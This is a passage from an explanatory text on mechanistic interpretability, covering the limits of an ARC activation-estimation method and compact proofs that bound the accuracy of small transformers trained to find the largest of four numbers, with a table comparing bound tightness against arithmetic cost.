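These results do not apply to a trained adder. The method assumes that the distribution of activations stays close to a bell curve, but training can make particular higher-order statistics important. The method also works less well on deep networks, and in practice it often takes longer than sampling because the code is not optimized for the hardware. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

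### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

A proof can guarantee that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value, whereas an estimate may be too high or too low. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves such bounds for 151 small transformers, each trained from a different seed to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so the researchers could also run the networks on all of them, which gave an average accuracy of 99.92%.

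Each network has one layer with one attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

With this explanation, the proofs can avoid checking every list. One proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network handles these lists correctly even in the worst order, the proof shows that it also handles the lists that combine them. The time this takes grows with the cube of the range of numbers, compared with at least the fourth power for running the network on every list. An even shorter proof replaces more of the checks with simplified descriptions of the weights.

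| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Use simplified descriptions of the weights | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

Raising the guarantee from 70% to 95% takes 16 times as much arithmetic. Closing the remaining gap of less than five percentage points takes another four million times as much.

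The 95.31% bound is certain to hold for lists drawn uniformly, but it is not very tight. By the 3/N formula, 64 random lists without an error would support about the same bound with 95% confidence. The certainty may be worth the extra effort for a high-stakes use, but a failure rate of up to 4.7% would be far too high for most such uses. The bound also doesn't apply to lists from a different generator.

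The proof can also narrow down where failures could be. In a typical network, it leaves at most about 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists unproved, so a tester could in principle find every failure by running the network on just those lists.

We can use the mechanism to choose some inputs to try first. In a list such as 40, 39, 39, 39, the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention, so the network has little margin for error. The copying step is also unreliable for some of the smallest numbers, up to about 6. Only 2,401 lists consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so a test with 1,000 random lists has a 13% chance of including at least one.

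*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using compact proofs to judge explanations, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound on the network's accuracy. The proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If an analyst doesn't know how small unexplained errors in different parts of a network combine, the proof must cover the case where they all favour a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors can grow quickly from one part to the next, until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful even though the network almost never fails.
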